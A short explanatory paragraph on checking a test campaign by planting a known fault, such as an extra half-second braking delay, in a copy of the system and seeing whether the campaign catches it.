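Before relying on a test campaign that found no faults, testers can plant a fault in a copy of the system under test, such as an extra half-second delay before braking, and run the whole campaign on the copy. If the campaign misses the planted fault, its clean result for the original is weak evidence that the original brakes on time. If it finds the fault, testers know that it can detect faults of that kind and size, and they can repeat the exercise with a shorter delay or a sensor blind spot.
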